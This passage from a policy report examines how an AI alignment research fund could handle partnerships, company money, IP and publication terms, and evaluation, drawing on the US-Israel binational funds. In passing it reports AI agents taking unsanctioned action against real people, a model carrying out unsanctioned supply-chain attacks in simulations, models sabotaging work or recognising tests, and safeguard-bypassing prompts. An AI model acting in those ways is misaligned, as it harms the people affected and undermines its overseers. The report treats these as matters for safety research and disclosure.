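Even a foreign partner chosen in a hurry slightly improves the chances of a team that lacks the skills its project needs. A team that already has those skills gains nothing from a foreign partner, and choosing one in a hurry halves its chances of success. Requiring a foreign partner therefore makes most sense if most good projects need skills from both countries and applicants have plenty of time to look for partners.

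Neither condition seems to hold for alignment research. The two Stanford researchers who study optimisers would have needed to add someone from another country to qualify under a BSF-style rule. The Alignment Project gave applicants six weeks to apply. UK AISI also recommended that the projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with two to four years for BSF's grants. That is very little time for two groups that have never worked together.

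A better policy would be to make partners optional and pay the extra cost of working with them. Teams that don't need a partner would then have no reason to add one. The fund could ask any team with a partner to explain what each side can do that the other can't. NSF-BSF applicants already have to explain why the Israeli scientist's contribution is critical to the project.

Governments can also help researchers find partners without making a partnership a condition of the grant. BIRD introduces companies to possible partners, and its director reports that many of the resulting partnerships continue even though BIRD never funded them. The Alignment Project offered to match independent researchers with an institution that could manage their grant, and it could also match researchers with collaborators.

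BSF also has useful start-up grants for newcomers, which go to teams in which at least one scientist finished a doctorate less than ten years earlier. Applicants don't need preliminary results, and an established scientist can join the team unpaid. About 40% of these applications succeeded in 2021, compared with 27% of all applications in that competition. A similar scheme could help people who move into alignment research from other fields, perhaps by counting the years since they began working on AI safety.

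### When AI companies help pay

The AI companies that support the Alignment Project could try to steer it away from research that might embarrass them. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant doesn't create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and that it funds more of the projects experts had already vetted.

UK AISI announced OpenAI's involvement in February 2026, five months after applications closed and shortlisting was due to finish. The fund's £27 million averages about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, so OpenAI's £5.6 million would have paid for roughly 12. If the selection board simply used the money to fund projects further down its ranking, OpenAI had no influence over which projects won.

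However, the rule letting funders apply their own criteria would allow a company to direct its money to the projects it prefers. OpenAI's statement appears to rule this out for OpenAI, but the rule applies to every funder, including any company that joins later.

Companies can also influence research without scoring proposals. Anthropic and Amazon backed the fund from the start, so applicants knew that some of the money came from them. Someone who wanted to expose a weakness in Anthropic's models might have chosen a different topic or applied elsewhere. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be very hard to detect because the fund has no record of proposals that people decide not to write. OpenAI's money couldn't have had this effect in the first round, when applicants didn't know about it, but it could in any later round.

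The fund also has to manage scientists' conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio is one of the project's expert advisers, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won one of the 60 grants. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. Under the published procedure, separate panels choose the grants, and conflicts of interest are to be considered from the first stage. The field is so small that excluding everyone with a connection to an applicant would leave few good advisers. The fund could instead publish the names of its panel members and record who stood aside from each decision.

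BSF asks reviewers to declare personal relationships, recent collaborations and whether they supervised an applicant's doctorate. An alignment fund should also ask them to declare jobs, consulting work and shares in AI companies, because many of the best reviewers have worked for one or may want to.

Refusing company money altogether would be safest, but on the figures above, the first round would have funded about 12 fewer projects. A fund can accept the money and still limit companies' influence by putting it into a common pot before selection starts and keeping companies out of the scoring. If a company insists on scoring proposals, the panel should finish its own ranking first, and the fund should publish how many decisions changed afterwards.

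Companies can still contribute their knowledge. BSF lets a company scientist be a full partner in a project but doesn't pay for that scientist's research. Under the same rule, an engineer at Anthropic could help a university team work with an unreleased model, while the company would control neither the grant nor the choice of project.

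## Writing the terms on intellectual property and publication

Once a fund has chosen a project, it signs a contract with the researchers that sets out who owns the results, who else can use them and whether the researchers can publish. Researchers seldom get much chance to change this contract. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants for Alignment Project grants that the terms were typically not negotiable, then gave winners two weeks to review and sign them. The fund therefore has to get its template right, and a template written for commercial products won't suit alignment research.

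Intellectual property (IP) includes patents, copyright in software and trade secrets. Background IP is what the partners bring to a project, and foreground IP is what the project creates. The two can be hard to separate because software written during a project usually contains older code.

### BIRD's model contract

BIRD Foundation's *Cooperation and Project Funding Agreement* (2025) is the contract that the foundation signs with an American and an Israeli company. BIRD takes no shares in the companies and no ownership of the technology, so the contract leaves the companies to divide the results in their own agreement. BIRD Foundation's *Guidelines for the Bi-Lateral Collaboration Agreement* (2025) gives only brief advice on how to divide them. Each company typically keeps its background IP, and the two should agree on who owns new technology and improvements to the background IP. If their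 agreement contradicts BIRD's contract, BIRD can rely on its contract.

BIRD can pass the companies' technical and financial reports to reviewers, auditors and officials of both governments. This right overrides the rest of the contract, presumably including BIRD's promise to protect information the companies have marked as confidential. This hardly matters for most products, but a report on a safety project might describe how to defeat the safeguards of a model that millions of people use, and some of the officials who read it could have colleagues whose job is to break into computer systems.

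The companies must acknowledge BIRD's support and send it a copy of anything they publish, but BIRD has no right to see a draft first.

Until the companies have repaid their grant out of sales, BIRD also has some control over who gets the technology. A company can't sell the technology outright without BIRD's written consent, which BIRD can refuse at its sole discretion. The rules are milder if someone buys the company itself. The company can avoid immediate repayment by naming the buyer before the deal closes and getting BIRD's approval, which can't be unreasonably withheld. The buyer must also promise in writing to continue the project, or keep marketing the product, with at least as much effort as before. BIRD's board can issue directives about buyers, particularly those operating from places under trade sanctions.

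A free product never makes the sales that would end these restrictions. A team can publish its software under an open licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change it, without BIRD's consent because the team still owns the software. But to transfer ownership even twenty years later, perhaps to a charity that has offered to maintain it, the team will need consent unless it has repaid the grant from other money.

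The two governments get more than the foundation does. Each receives a permanent, royalty-free licence to make, use and sell the product for governmental purposes anywhere in the world. Both can also use the resulting data and know-how for any noncommercial purpose. However, while the technology is on the market, a government has to pay the normal fee for it, so the free licence matters mainly when nobody is selling the product. The governments keep these rights after the companies have repaid the grant, and even if BIRD cancels it.

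The contract requires the companies to obey Israeli and American law and obtain any licences they need. It has no separate clause on export controls, so the companies have to work out for themselves whether one can send code to the other.

### Research contracts at BARD, BSF and the Alignment Project

BARD's *Guidelines and Regulations for Grant Management* (2026) come closer to what alignment researchers need. BARD allows no restriction on publishing results, except to protect a possible patent and its own right to use copyrighted material. It sends final reports to agricultural libraries in both countries and gives copies to the public on request. Institutions own what their staff invent, and institutions that invent something together negotiate shares based on what each contributed. Both governments get free licences.

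BARD's patent rules suit vaccines better than safety methods. An institution has to apply for a patent within nine months of first making an invention work, and the American or Israeli government receives the rights in any country where it doesn't. If a university left a safety method unpatented so that everyone could use it, it could lose the rights to a government that wants to limit who uses it.

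BARD's rule on unused patents is also worth adapting. An institution with a patent has six years to make reasonable efforts to put the invention to practical use. If it doesn't, the governments can tell it to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence themselves if it refuses. A similar rule would make it harder for a company to buy a safety method and keep it out of use. But six years is far too long for AI, and the rule covers only patents, whereas most alignment research consists of papers, code and data.

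A project funded jointly by BSF and NSF can end up with two sets of terms, because each agency pays its own country's researchers. The U.S. Code's *Disposition of inventions produced under contracts or other arrangements* requires NSF's research agreements, which cover only the American half, to settle who gets any inventions in a way that protects both the public interest and the recipient. GIF, the German-Israeli fund, asks grantees to follow the IP rules of their own institutions, which may also differ. In both cases the partners need an agreement with each other, because otherwise one side could promise to publish software that the other has promised to license.

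The Alignment Project can have the same problem, since the UK AI Security Institute lists 16 backers and each can use its own terms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which funds the institute, has a template *Grant Funding Agreement* under which the institution that receives the grant owns what it produces. The British government gets a permanent, free licence to use this material to support other projects, and "use" includes publishing it, licensing it to others and selling products that contain it. This is much broader than BIRD's licence. If a university never released its code, British officials could probably release it themselves, provided they had a copy.

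The Canadian and Australian governments get no licence under this template, so they would depend on Britain to pass one on. The template doesn't require researchers to publish anything or to release code or data, but it lets them charge publishing costs to the grant. Unlike BIRD's contract, it specifically requires them to obey export-control laws in every country where they are registered or operate.

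The template's definitions overlap and need revising. Background IP includes anything a recipient develops during the grant for unrelated purposes, but the material the government can use includes everything the recipient produces during the grant, even if it is unrelated to the project. Taken literally, the licence would cover a start-up's unrelated products. This is probably a drafting error, since the published version still has an official's margin comment asking whether a clause needs changing, but a start-up with two weeks to sign would still have good reason to worry.

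| Question | BIRD | BARD | Alignment Project (DSIT grants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the results? | The companies, as they agree between themselves | The institutions that produced them | The institution that receives the grant |
| What can governments do with them? | Use them for governmental purposes, at the normal price while they are on the market | Use them for governmental purposes, free | Britain can use, publish, license and sell them to support other projects |
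| Can the funder restrict publication? | No | Only to protect a patent or its copyright licence | Not in the template, but funders can set limits case by case |
| Must researchers release code and data? | No | No | No |
| What if someone buys a partner? | The foundation reviews the buyer until the companies have repaid the grant | No specific rule | The government can stop the grant and reclaim it if the sale harms the project or raises security concerns |

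### A tool that detects deception

Suppose a university in Boston and a start-up in Toronto receive $1 million from a joint American and Canadian fund to build a tool that detects deception in AI models. The start-up has already written a "recorder", software that captures what happens inside a model while it answers a question, and improves this recorder for the project. The university writes a detector that searches the recordings for signs of deception, and both teams collect examples of honest and deceptive answers to train it. BIRD funds only companies, so this example assumes the fund has adapted BIRD's contract to include a university.

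| Item | Kind of IP | Likely owner | Who can use it under BIRD's terms | Who can use it under open-release terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recorder | Background | Start-up | The start-up and anyone it licenses; the governments can buy it at a reasonable price | The same, plus anyone who needs it to run the detector |
| Improvements to the recorder | Foreground | Start-up, if the partners agree | The start-up, its licensees and the governments | Anyone |
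| Detector | Foreground | University | The university, its licensees and the governments | Anyone |
| Training examples | Foreground | Both | Both partners, their licensees and the governments | Anyone |

The owners are the same under both sets of terms, and open release changes only who can use the work. The improvements are harder to release, because they may consist of a few hundred changed lines scattered through the start-up's old code, and nobody can run them without the rest of that code. The partners should decide before they start whether to write the improvements as a separate add-on or to release some of the old code too.

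Eighteen months after the project ends, a large AI developer buys the start-up. The tool has recently detected deception by one of the developer's own models, so the developer might prefer that the tool were no longer available.

Under BIRD's terms, the fund can't block this purchase. If the developer promises to keep marketing the tool and the fund approves, nobody has to repay anything immediately. If the developer refuses, the fund can demand about $1.13 million plus inflation, which is trivial for a company of that size. But BIRD's contract makes the partners jointly liable, so if the start-up didn't pay, the fund could ask the university for the whole amount. That could be a serious sum for the university, which had no part in the sale.

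Once the fund has its money, the developer can withdraw the recorder. The university still owns the detector, but the detector doesn't work without the recorder, which the university can keep using only if the partners' agreement gave it a licence that binds new owners. The governments keep their licence, and they no longer have to pay for the improvements because nobody is selling them. However, BIRD's contract requires the companies to deliver reports, not source code, so officials may have no version they can inspect or adapt. It's also unclear whether a licence for governmental and noncommercial purposes would let them publish the tool for other AI companies to use.

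The developer would have had a harder time buying only the recorder's code, because that would have counted as an outright sale and the fund could have refused its consent. A well-advised buyer would therefore buy the company instead.

Under open-release terms, the partners have already published the detector, the improvements and enough of the recorder to run them. The developer gets the start-up's engineers and any future versions, but it can't withdraw the published version, which other researchers can keep using and improving. They may struggle to keep it working on new models without the original engineers, so the fund should budget for maintenance as well as release. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) already pays for this sort of software through the funding track for open-source tools in *Scaling Trust*.

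Open release fails if the developer buys the start-up before the partners publish. The fund can guard against this by holding a copy of the code, updated with each payment, and the right to release it if someone buys the company that owns it.

The start-up also has to be willing to sign. Suppose, using invented figures, that it could sell itself for $20 million if the recorder's code stays secret, but for only $8 million if the code is made public. A sensible founder would not give up $12 million for a share of a $1 million grant. The fund should therefore ask for as little background IP as possible. It could let the start-up keep the code secret in return for a permanent, free licence for safety researchers to run the recorder, or it could pay the university to write a simpler open substitute.

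The Alignment Project's terms would give a mixed result. DSIT makes each grant to a single institution, so the university would probably hold it and the start-up would be a subcontractor. The takeover clause applies only to the grant holder, and the agreement lasts only as long as the funding, so the clause wouldn't affect this purchase. The British government could still publish whatever its licence covered. The start-up might instead have received venture capital through the project. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that such investments may bring further limits on commercial or sensitive information, and an investor who hopes to sell the company has good reason to keep its code secret. The university could then be free to publish the tool, but nobody else could run it without the start-up's code.

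### Where openness should stop

Researchers should normally publish their papers, code and data, but some material is dangerous or loses its value once it is public. Test questions about biological weapons are dangerous to publish, and even harmless test questions lose their value once they are on the internet, because developers may accidentally train new models on them. A model trained on the answers will score higher without being more capable, or will look safer than it is. Researchers can publish the method with a few sample questions and keep the rest private.

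A programme can keep test questions secret for years, but it should keep a weakness in a model secret only briefly. If a team finds a prompt that makes several companies' models ignore their safeguards, it should tell all of the companies at once and give them a deadline, perhaps 90 days, to fix the problem. It should then publish the finding even if the problem remains, because a company with no deadline has little reason to hurry. If the prompt still works, the paper can describe the type of weakness and leave out the exact wording. Delaying publication achieves less when the model's weights are openly available, since nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

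Access to unreleased models raises a different problem, because the company that wants secrecy also has an interest in the findings. A developer can reasonably object if a paper reveals how it built a model, but it shouldn't be able to stop researchers from reporting that the model behaves deceptively. Before work starts, the contract should list the confidential facts, such as the model's size or training data, and leave researchers free to publish everything else. Somebody independent should settle disputes about the list. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended that policymakers create an independently mediated programme for access to closed models, and such a mediator could settle these disputes.

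### Publication review and political delay

A short review before publication can catch mistakes, such as a working attack that the authors left in an appendix. The fund's scientists may also know that a weakness affects a model the authors never tested. Authors often miss these problems because they have worked on the material for months.

The objection is that officials will use any review to delay bad news. Suppose a paper finds that a model deceives its testers, and the developer is about to announce a large investment in one of the partner countries. An official can delay the paper without banning it by asking for one more check, and researchers who hope for another grant will probably agree. A joint programme makes this worse because every government can ask for its own check. If three governments each take 30 days in turn, the paper is three months late, and by then the developer may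 have replaced the model.

UK AISI's record is somewhat reassuring. In September 2026 the institute published a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models, although OpenAI helps pay for the Alignment Project. It also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. But it is easier for an institute to publish results that embarrass a foreign company than results that embarrass a minister, and outsiders can't see what it has decided to hold back.

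Abolishing publication review wouldn't remove the pressure on researchers either. The Alignment Project's standard contract has no such review, yet DSIT can end a grant on 30 working days' notice without giving a reason. It can also suspend or reclaim a grant if one of the recipient's employees brings the department into disrepute. A researcher with an awkward result might worry more about those clauses than about a reviewer's comments.

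The review should probably be advisory, like the last check in the screening procedure. Researchers would send the fund a draft when they submit the paper to a journal or conference, and one panel of scientists from all the partner countries would have 30 days to comment. If the panel didn't reply in that time, the researchers could assume it had no comments. The draft would not go to ministers or press offices, so the fund would have to drop BIRD's rule on sharing reports with officials. An advisory review would occasionally let a harmful paper through, but that is better than letting governments suppress results.

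Running the review alongside the journal's own saves a lot of time. If 60 projects each produced one paper, a compulsory 30-day wait would add 1,800 days of delay in total and might catch dangerous details in two or three papers. American researchers could also lose their exemption from export controls if the fund required the wait or set a compulsory deadline for reporting weaknesses. For open projects, the fund should therefore recommend the 90-day deadline instead of requiring it.

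### Terms for an alignment fund

| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| Each partner lists its background IP before work starts and keeps it. | Partners can't easily separate old code from new code afterwards. |
| Each partner owns what its staff create, and nobody has to apply for a patent. | Ownership gives researchers credit and control of later versions, while compulsory patents would discourage use. |
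| The partners release papers, and the code and data needed to check them, under an open licence by the end of the project. | Outsiders can test the work, and any developer can adopt it. |
| Any background IP that a published tool needs comes with a permanent, free licence for safety research that binds later owners. | A company can't disable the tool by buying one of the partners. |
| The fund holds a current copy of the code and can release it if someone buys the owner. | The promise to publish survives a sale in the middle of the project. |
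| Every contributing government receives the same licence, including the right to publish. | No ally has to depend on another for work that it helped to fund. |
| Researchers can withhold only dangerous details, test questions and facts on an agreed confidential list. | A company or ministry can't declare a result confidential after seeing it. |
| The fund's scientists can comment on a draft for 30 days but can't delay it. | Researchers get useful advice without giving anyone a veto. |
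| No funder can end or reclaim a grant because of what the research found. | Otherwise a funder could punish a paper that it had no power to block. |

The open licence should be permissive, so that companies can put the code into their own products without publishing their changes. Many researchers prefer licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Those licences would bring more improvements back to the public, but some AI developers would avoid the code, and a deception detector does the most good inside the companies that build the models.

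## Measuring whether the research was useful

The older binational funds have had to persuade two governments to keep paying for them, so they have published many figures about their success. Most are counts of sales, prizes or satisfied companies, and few show how the results differ from what would have happened without the fund. An alignment fund will have no sales to report, but it could easily make the same mistakes with papers and citations.

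### BIRD's sales

The BIRD Foundation counts 1,086 projects in its general programme and $5.37 billion in direct sales. Including indirect revenue and its other programmes, the total is more than $10 billion from close to 1,200 projects. The direct sales look like a return of 13 to one on $412 million in grants.

Sales only measure what customers paid. Most of that money covers the staff, materials and machines that went into the product, which the two countries could have used for something else. The table shows how to get from a hypothetical product's sales to the benefit that a fund could fairly claim.

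| Step | Amount ($m) | What remains ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gross sales | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Subtract the cost of making and selling the product | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Add what the product was worth to buyers above its price | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Subtract the profits that rivals in the two countries lost | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Subtract the research budget, including the companies' half | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Multiply by the chance that the project needed the grant | 40% | 0.4 |

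In this example, $10 million in sales produces a benefit of only $400,000. A real project could do much better, because other companies often learn from a new technology without paying its developers, and the sales figure also leaves out that benefit. The last step is the hardest to estimate because a company that would have developed the product anyway reports the same sales as one that couldn't have started without BIRD. A government therefore can't tell from total sales which kind of company it has been funding.

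Some of the sales figures may not be separate evidence from the repayments. The Economic Strategy Institute lists sales and repayments for 12 successful BIRD projects, and for eight of them the sales are exactly 20 times the repayment. BIRD's 5% royalty would produce roughly that ratio, but real sales would hardly ever be an exact multiple of $20 in all eight cases, so somebody probably calculated the sales from the repayments. If so, these figures add nothing to what the repayments already showed, and they may be too low because they leave out everything the companies sold after they finished repaying. The $5.37 billion total must rest partly on other information, since it is about 45 times what companies have repaid.

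### Success stories and prizes

The Economic Strategy Institute produced the most ambitious estimate of what the three US-Israel foundations have achieved. Its study, from about 2011, drew on earlier reviews and more than 100 interviews with executives, officials and others. The institute estimated that the foundations had produced at least $11 billion in economic benefits, including at least $7 billion for the United States, and created between 18,000 and 50,000 American jobs. It ended the study by urging the US government to give the foundations more money.

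The estimate for BIRD shows how the study reached such large numbers. It reports a 600% return on investment, calculated by dividing companies' after-tax profits by the grants they hadn't repaid. The profit figure is simply 20% of estimated sales. The calculation leaves out the companies' own research spending, which must have been at least as large as the grants, and attributes all of the profit to BIRD.

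The study's best-known success also looks smaller in the main text than in the summary, which attributes annual sales of $100 million to KLA's BIRD grant. The main text gives $100 million as the total, including $72 million from 1993 to 1995. KLA's Israeli partner was also called KLA. Until 1996, BIRD allowed related companies to apply together, and five of the 12 projects in the repayment list paired companies with the same name. These companies presumably didn't need BIRD to find them a partner, which weakens the argument that BIRD made their projects possible.

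In other examples, the study credits the funder with the value of a whole industry. BSF helped chemists in Tel Aviv and at Washington University make a compound that hospitals needed for PET scans. The study compares worldwide scanner sales of $723 million a year with the cost of the foundation and calls the return on investment "nearly infinite". The compound may have been essential for a time, but so were the scanners, the detectors and the hospitals that bought them. If every contributor claimed the full value of the market, the claims would total many times its worth. The study also notes that the US hockey team won nine gold medals in 12 world championships after it started using training software that BIRD had funded.

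The study's most striking claim, made in its summary, is that ten agricultural projects that cost BARD $2 million produced $1.7 billion in benefits for the United States. The main text cites a study from 2000 that put the benefits of ten "select" projects at $736 million. Elsewhere it credits a single project, on restricting the feed of young chickens, with more than $2 billion, which exceeds the summary's total for all ten.

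The 2000 study was probably by Norton, Mullen and colleagues, in *Economic Evaluation of Selected BARD Projects*, part of BARD's own 20-year review. BARD had funded nearly 850 projects by then, so ten would be about 1%. A fund that wants to put a value on its benefits would naturally choose successful projects, but the failures cost money too. The table shows the effect of including their cost.

| Calculation | Benefit to the US ($m) | Cost ($m) | Benefit per dollar |
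|---|---|---|---|
| Ten projects, benefit from the 2011 summary | 1,700 | 2 | 850 |
| Ten projects, benefit from the 2000 study | 736 | 2 | 368 |
| The same benefit, with the cost of all BARD's grants | 736 | 400 | 1.8 |
| As above, if BARD deserves a quarter of the credit | 184 | 400 | 0.5 |

The third row uses assumptions that are unfavourable to BARD. It assumes that more than a thousand other projects achieved nothing, leaves out benefits to Israel, and includes the cost of grants made after 2000. BARD's benefits still exceed its costs, so the study's selection of successful projects doesn't by itself make the fund a bad investment. The result depends much more on how much of the benefit is attributed to BARD, as the last row shows using an invented share of a quarter. The study asserts that one product, a fungus that protects crops from disease, would not have reached the market without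 BARD. For a scheme that let Californian farmers trade water rights, it says only that BARD was an important source of funding, but it still reports the scheme's full estimated benefit of $60 million.

BARD's review was partly independent. According to the covering letter in BARD (2000), an external committee ran the review and commissioned consultants from both countries to study the commercial outcomes of projects completed between 1988 and 1998. But BARD evaluated the scientific results in-house. BARD's *Excerpts from the Executive Summary* lists the fund's administrators, board members and grant recipients among the committee's interviewees, and few of them had reason to call for the fund's closure.

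BSF doesn't try to produce sales, so its supporters measure its success by prizes. In its study, the Economic Strategy Institute counted 38 Nobel laureates among scientists who took part in BSF projects. Three of them, Arthur Kornberg, Robert Hofstadter and Charles Townes, won their prizes between 1959 and 1964, before BSF existed, and a fourth won in 1972, the year it began. The institute lists only three laureates as having won for work that BSF sponsored. Those three, Aaron Ciechanover, Avram Hershko and Irwin Rose, shared the 2004 chemistry prize for discovering how cells label proteins for destruction, after BSF had supported the Israeli and American groups for about 15 years.

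One Nobel prize from about 4,000 modest grants is a good record. The other 35 laureates mainly show that excellent scientists apply to BSF, which is useful to know but is weak evidence of what its money changed. Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S.-Israel Binational Foundations* gives a newer count of 48 laureates and nine winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. The laureate count can only go up, because it includes former grantees who win for unrelated work.

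Asking whether grants start lasting collaborations would be more informative. Bengiat, Lazebnik and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-National Academic Funding and Collaboration Dynamics*, used publication records to study this at the German-Israeli Foundation. An alignment fund could cheaply collect the same kind of records from its first day.

### The Canadian government's evaluation

Canada and Israel set up an industrial research fund in 1994, modelled on BIRD, and each government contributed C$1 million a year. Foreign Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of the Canada-Israel Industrial Research and Development Foundation* (2004), commissioned from outside contractors, drew on documents, 44 interviews, a telephone survey and case studies. It covered 18 projects that Canadian companies had started since 1999, including those that hadn't sold anything. This sample was better than a list of successes,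 but the evaluators didn't compare the companies with similar ones that the fund had turned down.

Only three of the 18 projects had produced a product that was on sale. Two of the companies behind those products supplied sales figures. Nine companies with unfinished projects supplied forecasts, which the evaluators added together.

| Projects | Number | Sales to date and forecast to 2013 (C$m) | Expected return to Canada (C$m) |
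|---|---|---|---|
| On sale, with figures | 2 | 24.4 | 0.7 |
| Unfinished, with forecasts | 9 | 690.1 | 18.0 |
| No figures | 7 | – | – |
| Total | 18 | 714.5 | 18.7 |

The return is royalties and company taxes, discounted because the money would arrive years later. Canada had spent C$4.9 million on the programme, and the evaluators concluded that it would recover its costs if just three of the 18 projects reached the market. But three already had, and the two with return figures were on course to bring in about C$0.7 million together. At that rate, 14 of the 18 would have had to succeed. The evaluators arrived at three because they used the average return across all 11 projects, and most of that average came from products that didn't exist yet.

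More than half of the forecast sales, C$379.7 million, came from Metconnex, an Ottawa start-up that made switches for fibre-optic networks. It had begun its project only five months before the evaluation came out. Metconnex closed in September 2006, according to Laser Focus World's *Metconnex decides to shut down* (2006). Light Reading's *Competition Kills Metconnex* reported that it had apparently lost its main customer to a rival. JDSU, a competitor, then bought its patents and technology for $2.5 million but did not take on any of its business, according to *JDSU acquires Metconnex portfolio* (2006).

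Nobody could have predicted this in 2004, and the evaluators did mention in a footnote that a single project accounted for C$6.9 million of the expected return. The remaining expected return would still have covered the programme's costs. The main problem is that a company that has just won a grant has a reason to promote its project, so its forecast is weak evidence of what the research achieved.

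In the same evaluation, 14 of the 18 companies said they would not have done the project without the money, and all 18 said they would take part again. Companies that hope for another grant have a reason to give these answers, so the 14 should count as an upper limit. The tax estimate has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the workers and equipment would otherwise have produced nothing, when engineers who build optical switches can usually find other work.

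The evaluators were frank about the fund's administration. Several project files lacked reports, the fund didn't collect its results systematically, and a royalty on sales encouraged companies to report less than they sold. They made five recommendations:

- keep paying for the fund, and consider paying more
- record and publish results consistently
- communicate better with the government departments that supplied the money
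- fix the weaknesses in record-keeping and auditing
- replace the royalty with repayment over a fixed period, such as seven or ten years

The government kept the funding at C$1 million a year. The fund promised regular reports and better project files, but its board refused to replace the royalty. The government also used the fund as the model for new programmes with China, India and Brazil. A separate organisation, ISTPCanada, ran them until 2015. According to Research Money's *ISTPCanada latest federal research group to fold*, it closed with $5 million unspent, for lack of direction from the foreign ministry.

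Sixteen years after the first evaluation, the original fund still had trouble reporting its results. Global Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian International Innovation Program (CIIP) 2015-16 to 2018-19* (2020) found that 79% of the projects the fund supported between 1996 and 2015 had never reported any commercial results. It also cites Eurostars, a European programme in which 13% of projects never reached the market and another 10% withdrew before they began. The Canadian fund may have chosen worse projects, or its companies may have stopped submitting reports, but its records don't show which. Some projects did succeed, including a joint project that put a Canadian company's radiation detectors into an Israeli heart scanner that earned C$7 million in its first 18 months.

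Canadian officials then asked their minister for permission to replace Canada and Israel's common fund, partly because evidence about its results was poor. By November 2020, the two countries' innovation agencies were inviting proposals themselves, each giving grants to its own country's companies, according to Israel Innovation Authority's *Canada* (2020).

### Four measures for alignment research

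Papers and citations are easy to count and increase when an alignment fund spends more, but they don't show whether anybody is safer. To judge usefulness, a fund needs to test whether the research is new and sound, whether anyone uses it, and whether it would have happened without the funding. Outside experts can judge novelty when a paper appears by comparing it with earlier work. The other tests need data that the fund has to plan in advance to collect.

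| Measure | Data to collect | When | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Whether an outside team gets the main result, and how large the effect is | Within six months of publication | Choose a friendly team or an easy result |
| Adoption | Decisions that developers or government testers changed because of the work | One, two and four years after publication | Count mentions as use |
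| Survival on newer models | The size of the effect on each new generation of models | Every six months for two years | Adjust the method for each new model |
| Researchers who stay | What newcomers to the field are now working on | Every year for five years | Count people who were already in the field |

Navaie's small sample suggests that other researchers seldom replicate results, so the fund has to arrange replication itself. It should pick papers by lottery, because authors who can volunteer their papers will offer the results they are most sure of. It should also choose the replicating team, exclude anyone who has recently worked with the authors, and agree beforehand on which result matters and how closely the replication must match it. For a theoretical paper, another mathematician or a computer proof checker can verify the proof, but someone should also check whether its assumptions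 describe real AI systems.

Suppose a fund with 60 papers pays for 15 replications at a hypothetical £60,000 each. The total of £900,000 is about 3% of the Alignment Project's £27 million. If 12 of the 15 succeed, probably between 55% and 93% of all 60 papers would replicate. That range is wide, but it is still much better evidence than most funders have. The fund should publish the failures with the authors' replies and shouldn't punish authors for them, because punishment would lead the next grantees to make claims too vague to test.

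Governments will care most about adoption, but it is the easiest measure to inflate. A developer can mention a method in a new model's safety report without having relied on it. Download counts can mislead too, because a student who tries a tool once counts as much as a company that uses it every day. The fund should ask developers and government testers to name a decision that the research changed, such as delaying a release, adding a test or dropping a technique. Dropped techniques are important to count because they can show that a negative result was useful. For example, a developer that read the midtraining study and stopped relying on its model's stated principles would have made good use of the study.

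Some of these answers will be confidential, so an independent evaluator could collect them privately and publish only totals. The evaluator should also check for conflicts of interest. UK AISI funds alignment research and tests models, so it could raise its own score by using its grantees' methods. OpenAI and Anthropic support the Alignment Project and could do the same. Adoption by an organisation that didn't support the research is stronger evidence that the research was useful. If a method improves performance as well as safety, the evaluator should ask why the developer adopted it. Otherwise, the fund may claim capability work as a safety success.

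A method can also be sound when it appears and stop working a year later. If it keeps a fraction s of its effect each time developers bring out a new generation of models, its effect after n generations is:

Eₙ = E₀ × sⁿ

Suppose a method cuts the rate at which a model sabotages its work by 50 percentage points, and s is 0.8. After four generations, it cuts the rate by only about 20 points. If a new generation arrives every six months, four generations take two years, which is how long some grants last. Real methods won't decay so smoothly, and some may fail all at once when models learn to recognise a test.

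To measure whether a method keeps working, the fund needs to rerun the same test on new models and keep some test questions private. Each time, it should report one result for the original method and one for a version its authors have adjusted. If only the adjusted version works, the method is still useful, but it will need permanent maintenance and a budget for it. A method that lasts only two years may still have been worth the money if it protected the models people used during that time.

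The final measure is whether people stay in the field. Researchers are scarce, so a grant that brings a good economist or mathematician into it for a decade could be worth more than the paper it paid for. The Economic Strategy Institute's study mentions one scientist who had trained 40 graduate students, many of whom went on to train their own. A fund can track this by asking each team once a year who is working on what.

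A fund's overall retention rate can hide how few newcomers stay, because most grantees already work in the field when they start. Suppose a fund announces that 45 of its 60 lead researchers, or 75%, are still in the field after three years. If 40 of them already worked on alignment and 36 of those stayed, only nine of the 20 newcomers did, or 45%. The fund also has to decide whether to count someone who leaves for an AI company's safety team as having stayed, and whether to keep counting them if they later move to making models more capable. Job titles don't reliably show what people work on, so the evaluator should look at what they publish or ask them. Even an accurate retention rate for newcomers doesn't show how many would have entered the field without a grant. Estimating that requires a comparison with similar people who didn't get one.

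Collecting all this takes work that busy researchers will put off. The Canadian fund required companies to submit a final report within 60 days of completing a project and to explain any difference between their latest sales forecasts and those in their proposal, but reports were still missing from several project files. An alignment fund could hold back the last 5% of each grant until the team delivers its data, and pay a small fee for each yearly update after that. It should also write down, before a project starts, what result would count as a failure, because otherwise a team can nearly always find something in its results to call a success.

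### The Alignment Project's first results

The Alignment Project has so far mostly reported what it has spent. The UK AI Security Institute says the first round provides more than £27 million for over 60 projects. The Institute announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, so a six-month project that started straight away would have ended around August, and longer ones are still under way.

By December 2026 the grants had produced at least one substantial paper, the study of alignment midtraining by Baines and colleagues. The study is novel, and its soundness is easy to test. An outside team could replace a different 2% of the training examples and see whether the model still stops following its charter. Running the test on newer and larger models would show whether the weakness persists.

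It is too early to know whether developers have changed anything because of the study. Coefficient Giving helped pay for it, so the credit is shared. If both funders count the paper in full, anyone who adds up their reports will count it twice. The Alignment Project has 16 backers of its own, so the same problem could arise with every paper it funds. The simplest solution is for the project to publish one list of results for all its backers, naming any outside funders next to each paper.

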